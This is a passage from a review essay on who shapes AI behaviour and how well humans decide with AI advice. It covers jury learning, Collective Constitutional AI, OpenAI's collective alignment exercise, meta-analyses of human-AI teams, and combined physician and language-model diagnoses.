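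This is close to a null result for diverse raters. PRISM recruited an unusually varied group, but even if all of its members had agreed on traditional answers, their choices would have had little effect. However, GPT-4o both chose the training answers and judged the outcome, so the experiment shows what training can pick up but not whether people with traditional values would prefer the new models.

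The team used the more varied answers to collect a dataset, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are not in English. For 2,582 requests, at least ten people judged the same set of answers, so researchers can study disagreements that would be hidden if only one person rated each request.

### Juries of simulated annotators

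Gordon and colleagues looked for a way to give a minority's view more weight without collecting new labels. They started from 107,620 social media comments, each with ratings from five of 17,280 annotators. Their method, *jury learning*, works as follows:

1. A program learns to predict how each individual annotator would rate a new comment, using the text, the person's background and their earlier ratings.
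2. The developer allots the seats on a jury, perhaps with extra seats for women when a comment is about women.
3. The program fills those seats many times over with different annotators from the chosen groups and predicts their ratings.
4. It averages the ratings within each jury and takes the middle result across all the juries as the verdict.

The table shows how far predictions missed individual annotators' real ratings, on the scale from 0 to 4:

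| Program | All annotators | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer for everybody | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.12 | 0.87 |
| Jury learning | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The ordinary program was least accurate for Black annotators, and jury learning removed most of that gap. A version given only people's group memberships, with no information about them as individuals, was off by 0.81. Most of the improvement therefore came from information about individuals, which agrees with Sap and colleagues' finding that race only weakly predicts how someone will rate.

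Eighteen moderators of online communities then designed juries for a toxicity program. In the 16 juries that the researchers could analyse, non-white people's share of the seats was 2.9 times their share in the original data. The juries' verdicts differed from the ordinary program's on 14% of comments.

This is some evidence that changing whose views count changes the system, but the 14% combines the effect of new jurors with the effect of more accurate predictions. When both programs estimated the average rating of ten real annotators, with no change in who they were, jury learning was off by 0.27 and the ordinary program by 0.41, so jury learning would presumably have changed some verdicts even without new jurors. A cleaner test would run jury learning twice, once with the moderators' juries and once with the original mix. The jurors are also simulated, so the method depends on how well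 the program predicts the views of people who are never asked about the comment in question.

### Principles written by the public

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the public for rules instead of ratings. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, but left out people who had no familiarity with generative AI. Participants cast 38,252 votes on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and requests that training could not satisfy, which left 275 statements.

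They chose among these statements by *group-aware consensus*. A program sorted participants into groups that tended to vote alike, and found two. A statement's score is the estimated share of one group that agrees with it multiplied by the share of the other. If 95% of one group agree, along with 40% of a group half its size, then 77% of all participants agree, but the score is only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. The cut-off was 0.723, so the statement would fail despite its large majority.

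The team reworded the successful statements as principles, then trained one model with the public's list and an otherwise identical model with the list Anthropic had published for its chatbot, Claude. About half of the ideas appeared in both lists, but the public's list put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for disabled people.

| Measure | Public's list | Anthropic's list |
|---|---|---|
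| Knowledge and language test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School maths test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Social bias (nine kinds) | Lower on all nine | Higher on all nine |
| Resemblance to Americans' political opinions | 2 to 3 points lower | 2 to 3 points higher |

The bias test asks questions that lack the information needed to answer them and checks whether the model falls back on a stereotype. People who chatted with both models found no significant difference in helpfulness. The models differed by 22 points on another score, but the paper labels that score harmlessness in its text and harmfulness in its table, so it is unclear which model did better. On the Elo scale used, which comes from chess, a 22-point gap means that one side wins about 53% of comparisons.

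Oddly, the model with the public's principles matched the public's political opinions less closely than the other model did, across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined more often to give an opinion, in line with the public's wish for impartiality. People may not want a chatbot that shares their views. Kirk and colleagues' participants agreed strongly that answers should be factual and helpful, but they rated the importance of matching people's values at only 54 out of 100 on average, and their ratings varied widely.

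Since the two models were otherwise identical, the differences probably come from the lists. It is less certain that they come from the public's involvement, because a developer could also have written a principle about disability, and a second list by professionals might have reduced bias just as much. The tests also don't show whether either model followed any particular principle, which *C3AI* (2025) described as still an open question for Constitutional AI in general.

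OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) started instead from rules that OpenAI had already written, the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of several requests, and a version of GPT-5 ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. The people agreed with GPT-5's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some of the changes these disagreements suggested, postponed some and rejected others.

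The 80% is hard to interpret, because GPT-5 had already been trained on data about human preferences and may have relied on that data as well as on the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges this, and acknowledges that it did not check the final proposals with the participants. The exercise compared people's views with a document and did not test a model trained on the revised document. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents such public feedback as helping to keep humanity in control of AI behaviour, but in this exercise the company made every final decision.

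### Representation, accuracy and legitimacy

Most of these results concern how well models represent different people's views. Jury learning predicts Black annotators' ratings more closely, but no measurement could establish that a remark is "really" toxic. The model that used the public's principles was less biased, which is the closest of these results to a gain in accuracy, because a stereotyped answer is wrong when the question doesn't give enough facts to answer it.

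Some disputes about values also involve a factual mistake. A rater who doesn't know African American English may mistake a friendly word for an insult, and a speaker of the dialect can correct that. Sap and colleagues suggest either recruiting people who understand the dialect or explaining it to the raters. If explaining it works equally well, the raters lacked information, and a developer could supply it without recruiting different raters.

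Where no such fact is missing, the best argument for participation is about legitimacy, meaning whether people who dislike a decision still have reason to accept it. It goes roughly like this:

1. A chatbot will respond somehow to questions about religion, politics or grief, so somebody has to choose its default behaviour.
2. People disagree about the right default, and no test can settle who is correct.
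3. A developer's employees have no special claim to decide for everyone else.
4. People have reason to accept a result they dislike if the procedure gave nobody an arbitrary advantage.
5. A procedure in which the people affected have an equal say is therefore better than a private decision by the developer, even if the model becomes no more accurate.

Huang and colleagues take the fourth step from the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that developers should look for principles that people widely consider fair instead of trying to program in the true moral theory. Zhang and colleagues found 21 models leaning the same way, which weakens a possible objection to the third step, that customers who dislike a chatbot's values can switch to one with different values.

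*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that written principles have a further advantage because the public can read and debate them, whereas crowdworkers' choices are opaque. The argument is persuasive about the principles themselves, but debating them has little point if the model does not follow them.

Kirk and colleagues regard taking part as valuable in itself, but they admit that participation through ratings remains "thin", partly because raters seldom share in the profits.

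### Objections to asking the public

Anyone using such a procedure must first decide whom to ask. Huang and colleagues asked Americans who already knew something about generative AI, and Kirk and colleagues asked only people who spoke English. Even a perfectly representative sample gives a small group few votes, however much the system affects that group. A developer can define the relevant public for each system and reserve seats for those with most at stake, but this gives whoever reserves the seats a great deal of power. Gordon and colleagues reply that developers also allocate seats in ordinary training, without anybody noticing. The unplanned "jury" in their original data was 74% white.

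It is also unclear how to combine conflicting values. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the public's constitution as a kind of majority rule. That is only partly fair, since the consensus score would reject a statement with 77% support if one of the groups opposed it. But the score protects only groups that the program detects. Wheelchair users, for instance, might be spread across both groups and so be unable to block a statement. A search for consensus also tends to select the least controversial rules. Most people will agree that a chatbot should be honest and kind, but not on what it should say when the two conflict, such as when a user is proud of a bad poem. Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model.

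OpenAI raises the possibility of offering several defaults instead of one, each reflecting different values. The grieving user could then get a religious or a secular answer without affecting anyone else. This would not suit the target of a toxic remark, because other people's settings would determine whether the remark stays up.

The most troubling objection is that giving everyone an equal say may build the public's prejudices into the system. A representative sample will include people who score high on Sap and colleagues' scale of racist beliefs. Kirk and colleagues ask whether to limit what counts as legitimate feedback, since some people's preferences harm others.

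Excluding the public does not prevent prejudice, though. In a pilot analysis, Sap and colleagues examined Perspective API, a widely used commercial program for detecting toxicity. For anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

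A developer could also set a minimum of rights that no vote can override, as many countries' constitutions do. Huang and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they removed hateful statements before anyone voted on them. Somebody has to decide which rights to include, so the procedure is no longer entirely neutral. But the argument from legitimacy assumes that participants are equals, and a rule that degrades some of them would undermine the reason for giving everyone a vote.

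### When models do the rating

Collecting human ratings is complex and expensive, so developers increasingly use models to produce or check them. In Constitutional AI, a model makes the comparisons used to train a chatbot to be harmless, although Huang and colleagues' models still learned helpfulness from human raters. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o for labeling and judging in their training experiments. OpenAI used GPT-5 partly because the people who know what the Model Spec is intended to mean could not have applied it to hundreds of thousands of rankings. Models have replaced people in some whole stages of the work, but these cases do not show what share of all feedback now comes from models.

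Replacing human raters with a single model could easily narrow the range of views. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer B. Human raters' choices would preserve that split in the training data, and the Bradley–Terry formula would put the two scores about 0.4 apart. If a single model always picks A, the split becomes 100–0, and widening the gap between the scores always improves the formula's fit.

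Zhang and colleagues' experiments suggest that developers can avoid some of this. When told to pick the more traditional of two answers, GPT-4o agreed with human labels 86% of the time, and a model told to produce diverse answers gave traditional ones much more often than it otherwise would. The researchers conclude that models can express a range of values but express only some of them by default. A developer could therefore have a model judge answers by several sets of values in turn. But the model may portray a group as simpler than it is, as researchers found when they had models imitate survey respondents. The developer also has to know in advance which values to list, whereas a human rater can object to something nobody anticipated.

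Researchers could measure the effect directly by training separate copies of one model on choices made by people, by a single judge model, and by a judge model given varied instructions. People from several countries would then compare the copies without knowing which was which. OpenAI's exercise hints at what might be lost if models replaced people in this role. In one conversation, a researcher who had read the participants' responses inferred that they would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated process used the same material but did not produce this inference.

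## Experiments in which people decide with AI advice

Once a system is in use, people can still affect its decisions by choosing when to follow its recommendations. To study this, researchers usually show a participant a case and an AI recommendation, and the participant makes the final decision. They then compare the participants' scores with those of people working alone and, less often, with the AI's own score.

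### The standard experiment

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) reports a typical experiment, with 225 online workers in the United States. Each worker either looked for fake hotel reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds in photographs. For each task, 25 people worked without AI, 25 saw the AI's answer beside each case, and another 25 saw both the answer and notes about the kinds of case on which the AI did badly. Everyone judged 30 cases. The researchers told the people working with the AI that it was 90% accurate overall, but chose 10 of the 30 cases from groups on which it did much worse.

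Some researchers ask participants for their own answer before revealing the AI's. The researchers can then see who changed their mind and whether the change helped, but participants may become attached to their first answer. Other researchers, including Cabrera and colleagues, show the case and the AI's recommendation together.

These experiments test how well people use advice. They rarely test whether people have information that the AI lacks, because both usually get the same review or photograph. An online worker who reads a hotel review has never stayed at the hotel, whereas a nurse who has spent the morning with her patient may know things the AI doesn't. Experiments that combine independent answers are a better test of whether people have something to add.

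### Seventy-four papers combined

The largest summary of such experiments is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), the journal version of the meta-analysis that distinguished augmentation from synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues searched three databases for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023. Out of 5,126 papers, they kept the 74 that measured the performance of humans alone, AI alone and the two together. These papers contain 106 experiments and 370 comparisons, because many experiments tested several versions of a tool.

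They put all the results on one scale using Hedges' g, which divides a difference in average scores by how much individual scores vary. If participants' scores typically vary by 10 points, a g of 0.64 means a difference of 6.4 points.

| Comparison | g | 95% interval | Number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team against human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 | 370 |
| Team against AI alone | +0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 | 370 |
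| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 | 370 |
| The same, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 | 336 |
| The same, in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 | 34 |
| The same, where the human was stronger | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 | 121 |
| The same, where the AI was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 | 249 |

On average, the experiments showed augmentation but not synergy. Participants chose among options or gave a number in decision tasks, and produced something open-ended, such as a summary, in creation tasks. The gain in creation tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

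On average, teams scored higher than the human alone and (less certainly) higher than the AI alone, but lower than the better of the two. This can happen because the human is better in some experiments and the AI is better in others. Suppose that in one experiment the human scores 60, the AI 80 and the team 75, while in another the human scores 80, the AI 60 and the team 75. The team's average of 75 is higher than the human's and the AI's averages, which are both 70, but in each experiment the team scores 5 points less than the better of the two.

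Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that, judging only by what the researchers measured, using a human alone or an AI alone would have been better than using a team of both. That is true only for someone who knows which is stronger. An organisation that has tested neither might reasonably prefer the team, which is less likely to perform very badly.

### Hotel reviews and bird photographs

Two of Cabrera and colleagues' tasks show how much the human's own ability matters. The AI was equally accurate in both, and the participants came from the same pool and used the same interface. Vaccaro and colleagues give these scores:

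| Task | AI alone | Human alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People who judged the reviews without AI did little better than chance. The AI's advice raised their accuracy by 14 percentage points, but they would have been more accurate still if they had always followed it. On the bird task, people working with the AI were 17 points more accurate than the AI alone and 9 points more accurate than people alone.

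Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. A rough calculation supports this. If people and the AI make mistakes on unrelated cases, 100 cases in each task divide up as follows:

| | Hotel reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 40 | 59 |
| Only the AI right | 33 | 14 |
| Only the person right | 15 | 22 |
| Both wrong | 12 | 5 |

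Suppose also that the team keeps every answer that both the person and the AI get right, and never corrects a mistake they share. To score 69 on the reviews, people must then have picked the right answer in 29 of the 48 cases where only one of the two had it. Always siding with the AI would have given them 33. With the birds, they must have picked correctly in 31 of 36 such cases, while always keeping their own answer would have given them only 22. They therefore picked correctly in about 60% of these cases for the reviews and 86% for the birds. A different overlap in mistakes would change these rates, but the rate would still be at most 78% for the reviews and at least 78% for the birds.

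Better judgement about when to trust the AI probably only partly explains why stronger humans achieve more synergy. People who ignore every recommendation will match the better of human and AI if they are stronger than the AI, but will fall short of it if they are weaker. Sticking with their own answers therefore reduces synergy much less when those answers are usually right. But it could not have raised the bird score from 81% to 90%, which required people to change wrong answers and keep right ones.

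### Over-reliance and under-reliance

The same person can over-rely on an AI by accepting its wrong answers and under-rely on it by rejecting its right ones. The people judging the hotel reviews probably did both.

People may over-rely on AI because they stop checking its work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua (2022) in which recruiters with a high-quality AI evaluated CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. Campagner and colleagues' analysis of seven clinical datasets left open whether a strong AI makes people less watchful, but Dell'Acqua's result suggests that it can, at least among recruiters.

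Under-reliance has other causes. Gonzalez and colleagues report that people's trust in an AI can drop sharply after they see it make a mistake, and that they rely on AI less when the stakes are high, partly because they may have to answer for the outcome. For example, a doctor who will be blamed for a missed tumour has a reason to rely on her own judgment even if the software is usually better.

Reducing one problem can easily worsen the other. A warning that the AI makes mistakes may lead people to reject more of its wrong answers, but also more of its right ones. People need a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, and researchers hoped that explanations or confidence scores would provide it. On average, neither made a significant difference. Compared with the better of the human and the AI, teams scored −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without. They scored −0.12 when people saw how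 confident the AI was and −0.29 when they did not, but that gap could be due to chance.

One reason may be that an AI system can explain a wrong answer as readily as a right one. A participant who can't tell whether a review is fake may also be unable to tell whether the words highlighted in it are good evidence. Cabrera and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations made people accept more of the AI's answers, whether or not the answers were right. They also cite one in which showing people more of how a model worked made them worse at spotting its errors, apparently because they had too much to take in. As the example of the two judges showed, even a calibrated confidence score may not reveal which judge is right when they disagree.

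The notes that Cabrera and colleagues gave some participants were more direct. They described how accurate the AI was on a certain kind of case. A note about a spam filter, for example, might warn that it wrongly flags 53% of marketing emails. Such notes are close to a list of the cases on which the algorithm is weak. They made teams more accurate because people corrected more of the AI's errors on the cases with notes and followed the AI more often on the cases without them.

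The notes did not help in every task. They work only if people can find the right answer once they know the AI is probably wrong. This is automatic when there are only two options, but not when a bird might belong to any of several species. Somebody must also have discovered the AI's weaknesses in advance. Cabrera and colleagues argue that developers can't always simply fix the weaknesses they know about, because repairs often need expensive new data and can cause failures elsewhere.

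### Dividing the work

Another option is to stop asking a person to judge every recommendation. Only three of the 106 experiments divided the task between human and AI beforehand:

- Physical therapists reviewed an analysis of each patient and gave feedback to an AI system, which then produced the assessment. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 87% for the AI without their feedback and 75% for the therapists alone.
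- An AI system sorted images itself when it was more confident than it expected a person to be, and passed the others to a person. Together they scored 84%, compared with 75% for the AI and 67% for people.
- People edited summaries that an AI system had written. The results scored 5.5 out of 7, which was better than the AI's own summaries (4.7) but worse than those people wrote from scratch (5.8).

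The AI was the stronger partner in the first two experiments, and there was synergy in both, although the standard arrangement usually fails to produce it when the AI is stronger. The average effect across the three experiments was +0.22, but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true average could easily be zero or negative.

Gonzalez and colleagues built on the idea of dividing work in a broader framework, published in *PNAS Nexus*, for assigning each part of a team's reasoning, memory and attention to people or AI. For example, software might scan records continuously while people examine the unusual cases it finds. The team would agree in advance on when a person must review the software's output. Gonzalez and colleagues also recommend joint training and reviews after mistakes.

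The framework is a set of proposals rather than a new test. It cites the meta-analysis to support the claims that gains are largest where people and AI make different errors and that teams do best when people question the AI's advice. Both claims are plausible, but the meta-analysis did not compare studies on either point. Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that much of the evidence comes from laboratories, small deployments and early prototypes, and may not apply to long-term or high-stakes work.

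### What lies behind the average

Results vary widely around the average of −0.23. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that 97.7% of the variation between comparisons (a statistic called I-squared) reflects real differences rather than chance differences in who took part. Among decision tasks scored on accuracy, the team beat both partners in 140 of 315 comparisons, so synergy is common in these experiments even though it is not the average result.

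Some of the patterns in the data may come down to which partner was stronger. The supplement to the preprint by Vaccaro and colleagues compares the team with each partner separately:

| Comparisons | Team against the better of the two | Team against human alone | Team against AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation tasks | +0.19 | +0.52 | +1.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | +0.65 | +0.22 |
| Published in 2020 | −0.56 | +0.64 | −0.21 |
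| Published in 2021 | −0.47 | +0.60 | −0.11 |
| Published in 2022 | +0.01 | +0.58 | +0.82 |
| Published in 2023 | +0.11 | +0.81 | +0.67 |

In creation tasks, the team beat the AI by much more than it beat the human, so the AI was probably the weaker partner in most of them. This may be why the teams did well, and if it was the main reason, their advantage could disappear as language models become better writers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest instead that creation tasks suit teams because a person can supply the inspiration and leave the routine parts to the AI. There were too few studies to separate the two explanations.

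The improvement over time is similarly ambiguous. From 2020 to 2022, the team's lead over the AI rose sharply, while its lead over unaided people barely changed. This suggests that later experiments used AI systems that were weaker relative to their participants, rather than that people were learning to work with AI. The inference is tentative, because averages on this scale can't simply be subtracted from one another.

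The results also varied with the material people judged. Teams fell furthest short of the better partner when the case consisted only of numbers (−1.08, from 24 comparisons), but roughly matched it on images (+0.07). One would expect the shortfall on numbers if participants knew nothing beyond the numbers the software had. Teams with experts and teams with non-experts had the same average, −0.23.

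Most of the experiments also used image classifiers, simple statistical models or other systems that predate today's language models, and in 65 of the 370 comparisons the researchers made up the AI's answers themselves. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so the results apply mainly to people taking advice from older AI. If the pattern holds for current systems, teams will do worse than the AI alone more often, because the AI will more often be the stronger partner.

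The meta-analysis also excludes tasks that a human or an AI cannot do alone. For example, an app can describe clothes to a blind person but has no information about her taste or where she is going, so choosing an outfit takes both of them. Such collaboration may be among the most useful, but there is no score for each partner working alone to compare it with.

Vaccaro and colleagues also point out that a person may be worth including if they prevent rare but very serious errors, even if the team's average accuracy is slightly lower. Their estimate of augmentation may be too high, because they found signs that studies in which the team beat the human were more likely to be published. They found no such signs for synergy.

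### Learning whether the AI was right

Participants in these experiments seldom had a chance to learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and recorded what participants were told in each experiment. The typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 cases, and never revealed the right answers. Participants received feedback in any condition in only 10 of the 74 papers.

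In the typical study, a person sees the AI's recommended answer, accepts or rejects it, and moves on to the next case without feedback. After 30 cases, she still doesn't know whether she was right to overrule the AI. With feedback on a bird identification task, for example, she might notice that the AI often mistakes one kind of bird for another, and start to trust her own judgment on those birds.

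Berger and colleagues compared the team with the better of the two partners in studies with and without feedback:

| Studies | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| With AI explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

The brackets give the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value, according to their model. Feedback made a difference mainly when the AI also gave explanations, possibly because an explanation gives people something to test, such as whether the AI is usually wrong when it relies on the background of a photograph. People can test this only if they find out which answers were wrong.

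This would explain why explanations did not help on average, but there is little evidence for it. The figure of +0.30 comes from 24 comparisons in at most ten studies, and its range includes zero. No study randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have had better results for another reason, such as an easier task. The effect kept the same direction when Berger and colleagues adjusted for the other characteristics in the meta-analysis one at a time, which makes another reason less likely but does not rule it out. Berger and colleagues also count 172 comparisons with explanations, while the supplement to the original meta-analysis counts 142, and this difference is unexplained, since they say they used the original coding.

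Three studies that recorded every decision provide more direct evidence. Participants learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, but only when they had informative signals to learn from. Most studies report an average over all cases, which combines participants' early mistakes with any later improvement, so the benefit of feedback could be larger than the estimates suggest.

Even if feedback works in a laboratory, many real decisions don't provide it. A recruiter never learns how a rejected applicant would have done in the job, and a bank never learns whether a rejected borrower would have repaid the loan. A doctor may find out whether a scan was read correctly only months later, or only if the patient returns to the same hospital. Training people on past cases with known outcomes could provide some of the missing feedback. Researchers could test this by giving four groups the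 same AI advice, with explanations, feedback, both or neither, and scoring each group only on cases after the training.

### Could an ideal participant have done better?

Many researchers conclude from such experiments that people are biased or use advice badly. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that this conclusion makes sense only if a perfectly rational participant could have worked out the best decision from the information provided. The participant would need to know how the evidence relates to the truth and how the researchers will score each choice.

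They use the example of booking a flight with advice from an AI system that predicts delays. Suppose that participants first see 100 past flights. The AI predicted delays for 20 of them, and 12 of those 20 were in fact delayed. A participant who now sees a predicted delay can put the probability at 60%. If booking a punctual flight earns 5 points, booking a delayed one loses 10, and not booking scores nothing, her expected score from booking is

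0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 10 = −4

She should therefore not book. If the flight then leaves on time, she still made the best decision available, and researchers should not count it as an error of judgement.

She couldn't calculate the 60% without the record of past flights, or know whether 60% was too risky without the scoring rule. Participants who lacked such information would have to guess what the researchers wanted, and differences between their answers might reflect different guesses rather than different skill. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions. Of the 39 that drew conclusions about flaws in human decisions, only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one condition.

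In Cabrera and colleagues' experiment, participants heard that the AI was 90% accurate, but it was right on only 73% of the cases they saw. Those who saw no notes about its weak spots had good reason to overestimate its accuracy. If they accepted wrong answers as a result, they were partly responding sensibly to a misleading number.

This criticism casts more doubt on the explanations for teams' poor results than on the results themselves. A team that scored 69% when the AI scored 73% did worse than the AI, whether its members were careless or poorly informed. If real products also leave out the information people need, the experiments may predict their performance quite well. But better-informed participants might do better, so the results don't establish a fixed limit on human judgement.

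### Clinical studies and current language models

Reviews of medical studies have found a similar pattern. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, analysed 52 clinical studies and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that teams rarely outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Clinicians benefited more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they gave their own answer first. This may help explain the clinicians' stubbornness in Campagner and colleagues' seven datasets, where they always gave their own diagnosis first.

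Liu and colleagues also found that junior clinicians benefited more than senior ones. One would expect this if juniors have more to gain from copying the AI, so it is evidence of augmentation but not evidence that juniors contribute more to the team.

Most of the 140 studies reviewed in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reported benefits from human-AI teams, but they defined effectiveness inconsistently and usually measured short-term performance on a task rather than what happened to patients. The benefit may also be speed rather than accuracy. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes an experiment by Guido and colleagues in which human-AI teams screened patients for cancer trials as accurately as people checking records by hand, but much faster.

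Experiments with language models are beginning to test the AI alone as well. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pooled studies of clinicians who used such models. They found that, in the studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians using the model did not always outperform it. They describe the evidence as preliminary and highly uncertain.

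One experiment with all three scores appears in *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, which compared decisions on five clinical cases:

| | Average total score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 28.97 | 4.94 |
| AI alone | 33.80 | 1.12 |
| Physicians with AI | 33.62 | 2.50 |

The paper describes the physicians' gain as a 116.1% improvement in quality, but their score with AI was 116% of their score without it, a 16% improvement. The team and the AI alone scored almost the same, though with only five cases, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between them. Physicians' scores also varied much less with AI, as one would expect if they mostly adopted its answers.

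## Experiments that combine independent human and AI judgements

When physicians mostly adopt an AI system's answers, anything they know that the system doesn't has little effect on the result. Researchers can avoid this by having the person and the AI each answer without seeing anyone else's answer, then combining the answers with a fixed rule, such as a vote.

A group that combines independent human and AI judgements is a *hybrid collective*. Nobody in the group receives advice, so a poor result can't come from people misusing it. These groups are also easy to study, because once many doctors have answered the same cases, a computer can sort their answers into thousands of different groups and add an AI system's answers to each.

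### Physicians and five language models

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,133 written case descriptions from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise on cases with known answers. Doctors had submitted 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses for these cases. The researchers gave the same descriptions to five language models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, Mistral Large and Llama 2) and asked each for a ranked list of the five most likely diagnoses.

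Doctors can choose among tens of thousands of disorders, many of which have several names, so the researchers couldn't simply count votes. They combined the lists in four steps:

1. A program matches each diagnosis to a code in SNOMED CT, an international dictionary of medical terms, so that different names for one disease count as the same answer.
2. A diagnosis earns 1 point for first place on a list, 1/2 for second place, 1/3 for third, and so on.
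3. The program multiplies these points by a weight that reflects how accurate the source was on other cases. Each model has its own weight, but all physicians share one, because many of them had answered only a few cases.
4. The program adds up the points and ranks the diagnoses.

Here is an invented example in which everyone has equal weight:

| | First place (1 point) | Second place (1/2 point) |
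|---|---|---|
| Model A | Pneumonia | Pulmonary embolism |
| Model B | Bronchitis | Pulmonary embolism |
| Physician | Pulmonary embolism | Asthma |

The two models alone produce a three-way tie at 1 point each. The physician's list raises pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) to 2 points, so it wins. Agreement counts for more than an isolated mistake, so if she had wrongly put gallstones first, gallstones would have earned only 1 point and joined the tie.

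Groups that combined physicians and models were more accurate than physicians alone or models alone, whether individually or in groups. Adding one physician to a model improved accuracy for all five models, even though four of them were more accurate than the average physician. Adding more physicians improved accuracy further.

The strongest baseline was all five models combined, which did better than 85% of the physicians on the cases those physicians had answered. Adding physicians also improved on this baseline, but the article shows the size of the gain only in a graph. Among the individual models, the best gained least from adding physicians and the worst gained most.

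### Why the physicians helped

The models omitted the correct diagnosis from their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. When a model missed the diagnosis, a single physician had listed it 30% to 38% of the time, and a group of five physicians had listed it 55% to 65% of the time. These figures are for one model at a time. Physicians presumably solved fewer of the cases that all five models missed, because those cases were probably harder.

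For the model that missed fewest diagnoses, the published percentages imply roughly the following split of every 100 cases:

| | Physician lists it | Physician misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model lists it | 41 | 25 | 66 |
| Model misses it | 10 | 24 | 34 |
| Total | 51 | 49 | 100 |

Physicians and models both missed the diagnosis in 24 cases, compared with about 17 expected if their errors were unrelated. They therefore tend to miss the same cases, with an error correlation of about 0.3.

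But when a physician and a model were both wrong, they seldom gave the same wrong answer, whereas two models did so more often. Because there are many possible diagnoses, wrong answers tend to differ from one another, which leaves the correct diagnosis with more support when answers are combined. This can't happen on a yes-or-no question, where two judges who are both wrong always agree. Combining answers may therefore help more with open-ended questions than with the yes-or-no judgements that many human-AI experiments use.

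Newer models have since replaced all five tested, and physicians would have fewer mistakes to correct in a better model. The platform's editors may favour instructive cases over common, straightforward ones, so Zöller and colleagues regard the gains they found as an upper limit on what clinics could expect. Physicians could stop after one diagnosis while models always gave five, which favours the models when a correct answer anywhere in the top five counts. Two of the researchers co-founded the platform and have a financial interest in it.

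On the other hand, the physicians couldn't examine the patients, so the results could understate how useful physicians are. The groups were also simulated, and no patient received a group's diagnosis.

### A second person as tie-breaker

Few hospitals could ask five physicians about every patient. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a cheaper rule called the *hybrid confirmation tree*:

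1. A person and an AI system judge the case separately.
2. If they agree, their answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without AI advice, and that person's answer is final.

The researchers applied this rule to ten existing datasets, with 41,809 judgements by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. Every dataset contained answers from people with and without AI advice. The researchers paired people who had answered without advice, applied the rule, and compared the results with those of people who had received advice.

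The rule was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by an average of 4.45 percentage points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). In the 16 comparisons in which the AI explained its answers, the rule did better in 11 and worse in three, all on spotting fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right about these reviews only 51% of the time, so their judgements were poor for breaking ties.

The rule's advantage came from the cases where the first person and the AI disagreed. The percentages below are the averages that Berger and colleagues report, and the other figures follow from them:

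| Per 100 cases | Number of cases | Advised person right | Tie-breaker right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong | 21 | 7.1 (34%) | 14.9 (71%) |
| AI wrong, first person right | 13 | 10.4 (80%) | 6.1 (47%) |
| All disagreements | 34 | 17.5 | 21.0 |

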